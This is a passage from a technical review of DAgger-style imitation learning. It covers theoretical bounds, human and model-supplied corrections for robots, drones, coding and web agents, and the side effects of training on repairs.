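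Each retrained policy is a candidate in a propose-verify-adopt loop, and step 7 is the acceptance rule. Choosing the best of 20 policies on a small validation set is therefore subject to the winner's curse, meaning that the chosen policy's validation score tends to overstate its true performance.

### What the guarantees say

Ross and colleagues measure performance as a cost, so lower is better. A task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is how often the learner disagrees with the expert. If a cloned policy has error rate ε on the expert's states, then

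extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε.

If a policy has error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ uTε.

The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. It is about 1 if the expert can correct any mistake in one step, and can be as high as T if a mistake can't be corrected. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the first bound is 100 and the second is 1. The first is loose in this example, where the actual loss was 37, but on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T.

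The second bound follows from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner takes the first t steps of a run and the expert takes the rest. Increasing t by one changes who chooses a single action, in a state that the learner reached. The two disagree there with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u to the expected total cost. Going from t = 0, where the expert takes every step, to t = T, where the learner does, requires T such changes, so the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

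It remains to find a policy with a low error rate on its own states. This is awkward because every change to the policy also changes the states it visits. Ross and colleagues solve this with an argument from online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing conditions:

1. Treat the rounds as a game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, and its loss is how badly that policy matches the expert in the states the policy visits.
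2. In the next round, the learner chooses the policy that would have had the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. DAgger does this when it retrains on the whole dataset.
3. For losses of a suitable shape (strongly convex ones), this strategy has "no regret". Its average loss exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by at most γ_N, which shrinks towards zero roughly as 1/N.
4. Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy. The policies that DAgger produced then have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, plus a small term for the expert's share of the actions.
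5. At least one policy in any sequence is no worse than the average, so at least one has a loss this low on its own states.

After roughly uT rounds, the best policy's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant.

The guarantee is weaker for modern agents because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so step 3 doesn't strictly apply. The bound is also useful only if some policy the learner can represent imitates the expert well on all the collected states, since ε_N is large otherwise. If u is close to T, DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning. After a drone has crashed or a payment has gone out, the expert can't correct the mistake, so DAgger can only make such mistakes rarer.

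### The missing action for agent B

The expert labels the last screen of the form "press submit". Training on that label raises the probability of an action that agent B has never taken, which selection and self-training could not do.

B still has to reach the last screen before the expert can label it. Suppose B acts alone, makes 100 attempts per round and remembers every label. Half the attempts that reach a screen end there, so in the first round the best attempts get to about the seventh. After training on the labels for those seven screens, B gets to the eighth every time and to the tenth one time in four, which yields about 25 "submit" labels. The third policy completes the form. Mixing in the expert speeds this up. With β = 0.5, the probability of the right action on each screen is 0.75, and one attempt in 13 reaches the last screen, instead of one in 512.

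In this toy task, however, a single recording of the expert would be enough, because it contains the right action for all ten screens. A wrong action ends the attempt, so the agent never enters a state that the expert didn't visit. DAgger would become useful if a wrong entry opened an error message instead of ending the attempt. The expert makes no wrong entries, so its recordings would contain no error messages, while B would cause one on the first screen in half its attempts. With DAgger, the expert would see that message and show B how to close it.

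### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the classical analysis makes cloning look worse than it is. The bound T²ε takes the error rate ε as given, but if one network chooses the action at every step, a longer task provides more training examples per recording, so ε may fall as T grows.

Their result concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual way to train language models. The loss for one step is −log of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Added up over a recording, it equals −log of the probability that the learner would produce the expert's entire sequence of actions, apart from randomness in the environment. Minimizing it therefore fits whole runs, not isolated steps. With n recordings of an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the loss in reward is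 at most of the order of

R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The number of steps does not appear. If the task pays only for success at the end, then R = 1, so a longer task needs no more recordings. If every step pays, then R = T and the loss grows linearly, as in DAgger's guarantee. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert interactively can do better. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task.

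In the 100-step task, their analysis bounds the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run. If it departs in 1% of runs, it is off course for at most one step per run on average, even if it never recovers.

The argument depends on the learner's ability to represent the expert's policy exactly. The kart controller was a linear function of a tiny image, so it almost certainly couldn't reproduce a person's steering. A small model copying a much larger one has the same difficulty, as does a robot whose human teacher can see or feel more than its sensors detect. Foster and colleagues mostly study the case where the learner can represent the expert exactly, and say that interaction with the expert probably does help in practice, for reasons that current theory captures poorly.

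Block later worked on one such reason with Sriraman, Liu and colleagues. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert who acts at random a fraction η of the time, and a learner who must match that expert without the random actions. If the learner has only recordings of the expert, the number it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the task length in steps. With η = 10%, this factor is about 46,000 for 100 steps and about 1.7 billion for 200. If the learner can query the noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds grows only with the square of T, so doubling the task length quadruples it.

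At that noise level, only one 100-step recording in about 38,000 would be free of slips, so nearly every recording soon leaves the good path. A learner that stays on the good path can instead ask the expert for advice at every point along it. The expert's answers are occasionally wrong, but asking repeatedly shows which action the expert usually recommends.

In experiments on addition and school mathematics, methods that queried a noisy teacher interactively clearly beat cloning, while with a clean teacher the two were about equal. The theory mostly assumes that the learner knows how the noise works, but moderate unknown noise is also manageable if the expert would act deterministically without it. Together, the two analyses suggest that cloning is a reasonable first choice when the recordings are clean and the learner is powerful, and that corrections become more valuable as either condition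 fails.

### Experts the learner cannot follow

DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert, so it doesn't ensure better performance than the expert's. A limited learner may fall well short of the expert. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), DAgger trained simple, interpretable policies more efficiently than cloning. But even with the best imitation method, the policies for simulated robots and Atari games did not match their experts on average.

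DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad, which is a problem when some mistakes are unavoidable and some are worse than others. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car drives off, the expert's action is always "go straight", which is easy to copy. A learner that only tries to agree with the expert could therefore score well by driving off immediately.

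Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, scores actions by what happens next:

1. Run the learner up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Try some action there, possibly one that neither the learner nor the expert would have chosen.
3. Let the expert take over until the end, and add up the cost from the moment of the trial action.
4. Add the state, the action and this cost to the dataset, and train a policy to choose the action with the lowest later cost.

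Driving off the cliff now has a high cost, because even the expert can't recover from it. However, the method needs more from the expert, who has to finish the task on each run to produce one example, whereas DAgger gets an example from every state in a run.

The later costs also assume that an expert will do the driving. Suppose there are two roads to the goal, a short one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can manage the short road, so its cost looks lower. A learner that can't drive it accurately will still choose it and eventually fall off, although it could have driven the safe road. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge this failure. Choosing an expert whose abilities are not too far above the learner's, or measuring the cost with the learner in control, might avoid it.

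### Two rounds of corrections for a robot

*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao et al., 2026) used DAgger on two tasks for a two-armed mobile robot, folding a cardboard blank into a box and hanging a jacket on a rack. People first demonstrated the tasks without the robot, wearing a headset and grippers like the robot's, 393 times for the box and 261 times for the jacket. Software converted their movements into robot movements. The recordings captured hand movements but not contact forces, which both tasks depend on. The policy trained on them averaged 6.8% task progress, a measure that gives partial credit for each completed stage.

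An operator then watched the robot attempt the tasks and took over with hand controllers whenever it went wrong. Liu and colleagues collected 60 successful corrected runs per task, added them to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy from scratch. Average progress rose to 50.7%. In the second round, the operator corrected this new policy in another 60 runs per task, and progress rose to 79.8%.

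| Training data | Before corrections | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and complete corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Demonstrations and only the operator's parts of those runs | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Complete corrected runs without the demonstrations | not applicable | not applicable | 73.4% |

The second round helped because the first had changed which states the robot reached. Each round let the policy complete more stages, so the operator could then correct mistakes in later stages. Agent B progresses through the form in the same way. Liu and colleagues expect longer tasks to need more rounds.

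In this procedure, the operator provides actions only after taking over, whereas the original algorithm has the operator label every state. When the robot was doing well, its own actions became the training labels, which is a form of self-training. Training on the complete runs gave results ten points better than training on the operator's parts alone, but each experiment had only 20 trials, so that difference could be due to chance, unlike the improvement from 6.8% to 79.8%.

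It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from correcting the robot in its own states. The corrected runs were also the first data recorded on the robot itself, and they included the commands needed to press and grip. Liu and colleagues did not compare them with the same number of ordinary demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot throughout. They argue that such demonstrations are hard to collect for these tasks without help from a partly working policy.

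Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, compared human corrections with trial and error. They started from a general-purpose robot model and gave each method 50 additional runs on each of 12 simulated tasks. Their method, which used human corrections, raised the average success rate by 25 percentage points. A reinforcement-learning method that received only a success signal hardly improved, because it could not find the right behaviour in 50 runs.

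FlowDAgger keeps the robot model's weights frozen. The model turns random noise into actions, so FlowDAgger works out which noise would have produced the operator's action, then trains a small network to choose such noise in similar states. It outperformed two other methods that learned from the same kind of corrections but changed the model's weights or added an adjustment to its actions. Changing only the noise keeps the method stable, but also limits it to actions that the frozen model can already generate. If no noise made agent B press "submit", FlowDAgger could not teach it to, whereas ordinary DAgger could, because it changes the weights.

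### A stronger model as the expert

A stronger model can supply the corrections for a language-model agent, so a person doesn't have to label thousands of steps. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, to repair bugs in software projects. The expert, or teacher, was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in coding.

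An attempt consists of many turns. In each, the agent writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to search files or edit code. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher writes the action it would take at every turn, even when the student acts. The student then trains to reproduce the teacher's actions, given the actual history of the attempt.

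Li and colleagues compared this with several other methods. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the whole attempt alone, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This also teaches the student in its own states, but weak students spend many early attempts in hopeless situations. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's text. Another method, loosely modelled on AggreVaTe, lets the student act for the first part of the attempt and the teacher finish it, but unlike AggreVaTe, it doesn't score actions by their later results.

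The training tasks came from a collection called SWE-Gym. The table shows the share of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that each model solved.

| Training method | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
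| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Plain copying accounts for most of the gain. DAgger adds 4.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, in each case a little over a quarter of the total improvement. Its lead over on-policy distillation is under four points for both models. With 466 tasks, a gap that small could be chance, although it is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because that method trained on only 293 tasks.

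Other measurements support the explanation that DAgger helps by covering the student's own states. Li and colleagues let the 4-billion-parameter model attempt 100 tasks and measured the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's. With plain copying, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, so the student was drifting away from the teacher in the states it reached itself. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

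DAgger also learned faster at the start. With about 3,000 training samples, it solved 20% of a 100-task subset, while on-policy distillation solved 13%. This fits the concern about weak students, since the teacher's turns keep early attempts on track.

Every method that used a teacher taught the models to submit a repair more often. The 4-billion-parameter model submitted one on only 52% of tasks before training and on at least 97% after training with any of these methods. When the DAgger model failed to submit, the most common reason was that the attempt had grown longer than the model could process. More corrections of the same kind might not fix that.

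### A teacher that is the same model with more information

The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) use a copy that also sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution. The student first writes an answer without the feedback. At every token of that answer, the copy, called a feedback-conditioned teacher, computes probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student towards these probabilities, so that it learns to act as if it had already seen the feedback.

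Earlier methods of this kind minimize a divergence between student and teacher. SDPO, for example, uses the reverse KL, which is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Agrawal and colleagues show that a small step to reduce this divergence can make the student worse, even when the teacher is better than the student. Their example has three possible actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two columns show the student's probabilities, to first order, after a step of size 0.1 with each method.

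| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse KL step | After a forward cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better overall because it chooses the excellent action six times as often as the student does, but the student takes the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher does. The reverse KL step is driven mainly by this large ratio, so it takes probability away from the mediocre action. Most of that probability goes to the bad action, because the student already takes it often, and the average reward falls from 0.275 to 0.256.

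The remedy is to minimize the forward cross-entropy, −Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability). A small step that reduces this loss moves every probability in proportion to the difference between teacher and student. Moving 10% of the way gives a blend of 90% student and 10% teacher, whose reward is the same blend of their rewards, 0.9 × 0.275 + 0.1 × 0.325 = 0.280. A small enough step towards a better teacher therefore always helps if the model can represent the blend and the states it visits stay the same. The loss also needs only samples of the teacher's output, so the teacher could be a person or a closed model.

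Both losses are lowest when the student equals the teacher, so in this example long training with either one would end at 0.325. The temporary drop still matters in a loop that tests the agent after each short update, because the acceptance rule might reject the worse candidate. If the loop also replaces the teacher as the student changes, the student may never reach the better end point.

The full method, DistIL, adds a second term to the update, which also lowers the probability of earlier choices that led to strong disagreement between the student and teacher later in an answer. Without this term, the training signal at each token reflects only the disagreement at that token.

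Agrawal and colleagues compared DistIL with SDPO and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the rest of its group. On undergraduate-level science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5% before training. After five hours of training, it averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO. On programming problems with error logs as feedback, it solved 48.2% with DistIL, 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO. DistIL's lead over SDPO is small, and SDPO did slightly better in a few comparisons, such as materials science with a different base model.

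A third experiment tested problems like agent B's, where there is no success to reinforce. The training set contained 738 very hard mathematics problems, including some that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO left the models unchanged. DistIL showed the teacher the correct solutions, and the 4-billion model's average score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.3% to 55.3%. The best rival method reached 51.5%. Fine-tuning the model directly on written solutions lowered its score to 43.1%, so the gain depended on how the model learned from the solutions. The scores for all the methods are probably slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint.

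## Repairing failures without a human expert

Without a human expert, DAgger still needs an action that the agent does not take and some evidence that the action is better, which can come from different sources. On agent B's last screen, a rule such as "try every button on the page" supplies the action, and the website's record of submitted forms supplies the evidence.

Researchers have used five main substitutes for the human expert. Each adds knowledge that the agent lacks, and in most cases people built that knowledge into the substitute beforehand.

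| Source of corrections | What it adds | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The consequences of many alternative actions | Programmers who wrote the simulator or the rules of the game |
| Hand-written rules | Simple actions for recognisable situations | Engineers who wrote the rules |
| A library of skills | Short behaviours that work at one stage of a task | People who demonstrated each skill |
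| A stronger model | Broader competence | The company that trained the model |
| The same model with extra information | A diagnosis, error message or solution | Whoever, or whatever program, wrote that information |

### Search through the alternatives

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in a 2017 paper on the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search, which explores possible continuations from each position and picks a move. The learner is a neural network, which trains to predict that move. The network then steers the next search towards promising moves, so the expert gets stronger along with the learner.

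DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same idea to learn chess, shogi and Go from essentially only the rules, without any human games. Its network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the search explored several hundred continuations before each move, and the network learned to favour the moves that the search had explored most. The program also added random noise at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tried moves the network had almost ruled out and the network could learn the good ones.

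Search requires a system that can try an action and undo it. If agent B's last page has 12 things to click and the system can restore the page after each attempt, it will find "submit" within 12 attempts. A single round of training can then teach the agent to click it.

An expert's example may add little when there are few alternatives to try. Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, built a simulated reporting tool that works in three stages: choosing records, resolving duplicates and converting amounts. Each stage has two or three possible actions, which makes 18 complete programs. When a report is wrong, their controller finds the faulty stage, changes only the action at that stage, tests the change on a small sample and then checks the whole report. It stores what worked in a table, so the repair is a patch that changes no weights. With three small tests per task,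 the controller solved all 600 tasks that combined requests in ways missing from its examples. A method that could only replay whole demonstrated programs solved 6% of them.

A simpler controller that also repaired one stage at a time, but without the proposed score for ranking past evidence, did exactly as well, so the gain came from local repair rather than the new scoring. When a new version of the tool changed what each action did, the controller that used old demonstrations solved 70% of tasks, while one that ignored them and tried the actions in turn solved 79%. Results varied a lot between the ten simulated worlds, so the nine-point gap is uncertain. With six tests per task, both controllers solved every task, because a report never needs more than five tests.

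### Simple rules, tested by the learner's own flight

The policy in AeroRSI, Wu and colleagues' system for drones that follow instructions, has far too many alternative actions to try in turn. It chooses its forward, vertical and turning movement from 99 values each, which gives about 970,000 combinations. It sees two camera views, the instruction and a rough direction to the target. A flight succeeds if the drone lands within 20 metres of the target in at most 200 actions. The starting policy had learned from expert demonstrations and succeeded on 46.4% of 3,005 test routes.

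One round of the loop works as follows:

1. The current policy flies 7,611 training routes in a simulator. For each failed flight, the loop looks up the states 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions before the end. It then draws 2,400 of these states at random.
2. At each state it collects the action that the policy took, up to four other actions sampled from the policy, and three actions from hand-written rules. The first rule steers as if the target attracted the drone and obstacles repelled it. The second takes only the climb or descent from the first rule and keeps the original forward speed. The third keeps the original course but climbs more.
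3. For every candidate, the simulator restores the state, the drone carries out the action, and the current policy flies on. This stretch lasts 8 to 20 actions and always extends past the original point of failure.
4. The candidate's score is its progress towards the target in metres, minus 100 for a failure and plus 20 for a successful landing. To qualify, it must end the stretch without failing and at least four metres closer to the target, or land successfully.
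5. The loop replays the original action to check that it fails again or does clearly worse. It also flies the best candidate a second time and accepts it only if it qualifies again, with the runner-up as a fallback.
6. The policy trains to take the accepted action in that state, while keeping its usual actions in states that need no repair.

The score is a rough estimate of the value Q(s, a) under the current policy, and the ideal correction is the action with the highest Q. In AggreVaTe an expert finished the run, so the method could recommend an action that only the expert could continue from successfully. In AeroRSI the learner finishes the run, so the method accepts only repairs that the learner can continue from successfully.

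The same test can reject a correct action because the learner can't yet do the next step. If agent B had to finish the form for a repair to count, the right action on the ninth screen would be rejected until the tenth was repaired, because B gets stuck there. AeroRSI reduces this problem by flying on for at most 20 actions instead of to the end of the route.

### Results by round and what the rules contributed

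| Round | Success on test routes | Flights ending in a collision | Flights that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 38.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 29.5% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 19.1% | 6.8% |

The same policy's success rate varies by up to about two points between runs, so the third round's gain of 1.5 points could be noise. The gains in the first two rounds are far larger. The best earlier method that started from the same policy reached 56.9%. Most of the improvement came in environments the drone had trained in, where success rose from 48.4% to 75.3%. In unfamiliar environments, it rose from 36.9% to 46.2%.

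Many repairs climb over an obstacle, and the median peak height of a flight rose from 10 to 36 metres, so the policy might simply have learned to fly above everything. Wu and colleagues tested this on 999 routes with a ceiling 15 metres above the starting point, and the final policy kept 13.2 of its 16.2 points of improvement.

They also retrained the starting policy for one round on different kinds of labels, to find out which part of the method mattered.

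| Labels for the first round | Success on test routes |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 46.4% |
| The attract-and-repel rule everywhere, untested | 39.8% |
| A random choice among the three rules, untested | 49.2% |
| The three rules, tested by flying on | 61.6% |
| The policy's own samples, untested | 50.6% |
| The policy's own samples, tested by flying on | 51.7% |
| Rules and samples together, tested by flying on | 57.6% |

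DAgger with a simple planner as the expert (second row) lowered success by 6.6 points. The planner's labels reduced collisions, but the drone more often got stuck or flew away from the target. The same kind of rules became the best source of labels, adding 12.4 points, when labels were kept only if the policy could continue the flight from them. Testing the policy's own samples added only 1.0 point, probably because these actions were already close to its normal behaviour.

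In this experiment, selecting among the agent's own actions and training on the selected ones gained about 5 points over the starting policy, compared with about 15 when the actions came from outside. In the first round, rules alone beat the combination by four points. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the rules' repairs change a single part of the action and so teach a consistent correction. In the second round, the combination beat either source alone by about two points.

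The test must run each candidate for enough actions to reveal later failures. When the loop scored candidates after only two actions, the resulting policy's collision rate was 4.2 points higher. In one case, a sharp turn was six metres behind the other candidates after two actions, but the others then hit a palm tree and only the turn completed the flight.

### Actions that the policy did not use to take

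At 21% of the states where the original failure recurred, only a rule had supplied a working repair. Wu and colleagues later sampled new actions at these states from the starting policy and from the policy after one round of training, and let each policy continue the flight. The starting policy's samples worked 11% of the time and the trained policy's worked 62% of the time, about as often as at the other states. At 42 such states on routes not used in training, the rate rose from 14% to 58%.

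The states where the policy had almost no successes improved the most. This is evidence of new behaviour, because training that only reinforced existing habits should have helped least there. The successful samples also came to resemble the rules, with the share that climbed steeply rising from 12% for the starting policy to 42% after one round and 57% after three.

More sampling would have found some of these repairs, since 11% is not zero and four failed samples are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%. Part of the rise from 11% to 62% comes from the new policy flying better after any action. At the states that the first round repaired, the original failed action worked 27% of the time when the starting policy continued the flight, and 57% when its successor did. The growing share of steep climbs and the ten-point lead of rules over samples are clearer signs that the policy learned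 the rules' actions.

Further rounds help because a flight ends at its first failure, which hides any later ones. Retraining on the first round's repairs raised success only to 60.3%. Collecting twice as many repairs from the starting policy and training once raised it to 63.0%, compared with 66.0% for a real second round. Between 87% and 89% of the old repairs still worked when later policies flew on, but the failures had moved. On routes where both the starting policy and its successor failed, the two points of failure were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when one policy flew the same route twice.

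AeroRSI needs no human pilot during the loop, but it relies on a simulator and on earlier human work. The simulator can restore any state exactly, and it provides depth maps and the target's position, which the drone doesn't have when deployed. Researchers wrote the rules and the score, and experts supplied the first demonstrations. Each round took about 100 GPU hours, nearly all of them for flying, and training took less than half an hour. A real drone can't return to the moment before a crash, so outside a simulator the corrections must come from another source.

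### Skills that people taught beforehand

*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for repairing failures on real robots. People first demonstrate each short skill separately, such as opening a drawer, placing an object in it or closing it. A single policy then attempts the whole task. When a learned detector predicts a failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses a skill based on the scene, and that skill takes over from wherever the robot is. If Gemini classifies the repair as successful, the task policy resumes. The loop trains the policy only on the original demonstrations and the repaired stretches of runs that Gemini classifies as complete.

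On the drawer task, the first policy failed in all 20 test attempts. After one update, it succeeded in 7 of 20 without help from the skills or Gemini. Reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing the task never succeeded in more than 2 of 20. Like agent B, the policy had no complete success to learn from, but the skills could complete the task stage by stage.

| Task and measure | More human demonstrations | Skills in sequence, directed by a person | Policy trained on skill repairs |
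|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes, success | 80% | 77% | 83% |
| Drawer, success | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Making coffee, average progress | 46% | 39% | 71% |
| Sweeping, average progress | 63% | 55% | 84% |

The human demonstrations took the same total time as the repairs. Each method had one training run per task and 20 or 30 test attempts, so the differences on the first two tasks could easily be due to chance, but the gains on coffee and sweeping are larger. The trained policy's lead over the sequence of skills suggests that it learned to combine the repairs with abilities it already had.

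The skills repaired 70% to 77% of the failures that the detector had correctly flagged. Rui and colleagues calculate that three tries should repair at least 97%, assuming the tries are independent. But Jin and colleagues found that a robot's repeated tries often fail together, so the real figure is probably lower.

People still reset the scene between runs, but the skills can reduce the teaching needed for new tasks. Given ten demonstrations of picking up a sponge, a robot that had already learned to pick up cubes succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 5% for one that had not.

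### A stronger model that demonstrates the recovery

A general-purpose model can also produce the corrective actions itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026), the teacher is GPT-6.1 Sol, which controls a simulated robot arm by issuing commands and writing short programs. The teacher starts from a state shortly before or during a failure and works until, for example, the gripper holds the object securely. The frozen student policy then tries to continue the task. If it can't, the simulator restores the state where the teacher stopped, and the teacher continues the demonstration. As in AeroRSI, the learner's behaviour determines whether a correction is complete. Another check removes the teacher's clumsy or useless actions before training.

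In the main experiment, the starting policy failed on 67 of 300 training scenes, and the teacher produced 27 usable recoveries. A policy trained on these recoveries and the original data succeeded in 88 of 100 test scenes. A control given the same amount of extra training on the original data alone succeeded in 78. In an earlier experiment with a smaller policy, the retrained policy succeeded in 112 of 130 scenes and the control in 102, but that teacher had access to the simulator's exact geometry, which the student did not.

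Both differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.076 in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, by the same test). Zhang also used the 100 scenes to choose the starting policy. Each experiment covers one update, so they don't show whether repeated rounds would help.

### When reward has nothing to reinforce

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied an agent very similar to agent B. It has 35 billion parameters and uses screenshots to operate copies of real websites. On a copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, it often placed the right order and then kept clicking, which could place another order by mistake. It should have chosen the action "done" at that point, but the starting model gave each piece of that action an average probability of about one in a million.

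A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as verifier and teacher. Given the same screenshot as the agent, it judged whether the task was complete and recommended the next action. Sahu and Pandey's training method rewards good actions and trains the agent to imitate the recommended one. To separate the two effects, they trained on the same eight screenshots with each part switched off in turn, then counted how often the agent chose "done" on 34 new screenshots where the order was complete.

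| Training | Chose "done" | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not applicable |
| Reward only | 0% | 3 |
| Imitation of the verifier's correction only | 100% | 3 |
| Reward and imitation | 97% | 5 |

The reward moved the agent away from the harmful second click, but towards scrolling and clicking elsewhere. It could not reinforce "done" because the agent never sampled that action. Imitation did not depend on the agent's samples, because the verifier supplied the action.

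The table measures only whether the agent can stop when it should. Training on so few examples also made the agent stop before finishing some tasks, so Sahu and Pandey have the verifier approve each "done" before it takes effect.

The repair did not improve the whole task on Fiverr either, where the repaired and original agents each completed two of five orders. In those runs the original agent failed for other reasons and never carried on too long. On a copy of LinkedIn, where writing a note was the only missing step, the repaired agent completed 8 of 20 tasks and the original 0 of 15. These counts come from the websites' databases and did not involve the verifier, which in the screenshot test chose the cases, wrote the labels and defined the right answer.

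Other corrections were harder to teach. The agent learned to click a particular place on the screen in 53% or 71% of cases, depending on the task, but to find an empty field and write suitable text in it in only 14%. For the hardest clicking task, five runs of the same training gave success rates from 0% to 86%. An earlier draft reported 0 out of 14 and concluded that training could not teach this action at all. Most single-run results in this area, including those for robots, could be misleadingly high or low.

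### The same model, told what went wrong

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company in seven regions, to replace GPT-5.4 with a 31-billion-parameter model that costs less to run. The smaller model learned first from GPT-5.4's past conversations, then from its own mistakes. As in DistIL, the teacher is a better-informed copy of the student.

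An external frontier model searches the agent's conversations for failures, and a separate review has to confirm each one. The loop then determines whether the model, a tool or the written instructions caused the failure, and trains only on the model's own errors. For these errors, it cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes the smallest change that corrects it, using only what the agent knew at that moment. For example, if a tool had reported that nobody had picked up the order and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the repair may remove that claim but may not add facts that emerged later. Otherwise, training would teach the agent to state things it could not know.

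The student then writes a new reply at that point in the conversation, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that has also read the diagnosis and the repair. Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share was 4.35% after the first round, then 4.72%, 4.47% and 4.11% after the next three. The last drop was the largest, but it rests on small numbers, from about 23 errors to 11 in 559 test cases.

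The agent correctly resolved 95.3% of simulated cases at its peak and 94.1% at the end, both below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 points behind GPT-5.4's and finished 1.7 points ahead, though that lead could be due to chance. Engineers also fixed defects in the surrounding software between versions, so not all the improvement comes from training.

CARE automates the corrections, but a person still approves each release. Jiang and colleagues call it self-improving only in the sense that its experience and its teacher come from the model itself, because an external model diagnoses the failures. They did not let the model being trained diagnose its own failures, since it could reinforce its own mistakes.

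### The damage a repair can do

Training on a repair changes weights that the agent also uses in other situations. AeroRSI therefore gives a fifth of the training weight to 1,990 states from successful flights, labeled with the current policy's own actions. Without these states, overall success hardly changed, but collisions rose from 29.5% to 32.0%. About 30% of the repairs are turns, and the policy then turned too often on ordinary stretches, in 19.6% of its actions instead of 15.8%. From the second round on, AeroRSI also repeats some repairs from the previous round, but this made no measurable difference (success was 66.0% with the repetition and 65.7% without it).

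The training method matters as much as the mixture of data. Preference optimization trains a model to favour the repair over the failed action. When Wu and colleagues used it alone, the drone's success rate fell to 0.1%. In CARE it produced an agent that passed customers to a human at the start of the conversation and resolved 15.1% of simulated cases. Because that agent made so few decisions, it had the lowest error rate of the three methods compared, at 1.88%. A loop that tracked only errors would have adopted it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected replies also failed, producing an agent that called tools without stopping.

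Jiang and colleagues blame the small number of examples, 280 in their final round. The same kind of fine-tuning had worked with about 50 times as much data. They argue that training on a fixed text forces the model to fit every word, while training it to match a copy of itself changes it only where the diagnosis makes a difference. In AeroRSI, training the model to imitate the repair was stable with 837 examples, and adding the preference term did no harm. Short actions may be easier to correct without side effects than whole replies.

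Zhang's recovery training fixed 18 scenes that the control had failed, but failed 8 that the control had solved. In the earlier experiment, the counts were 16 and 6. Some of these changes are probably due to random variation.

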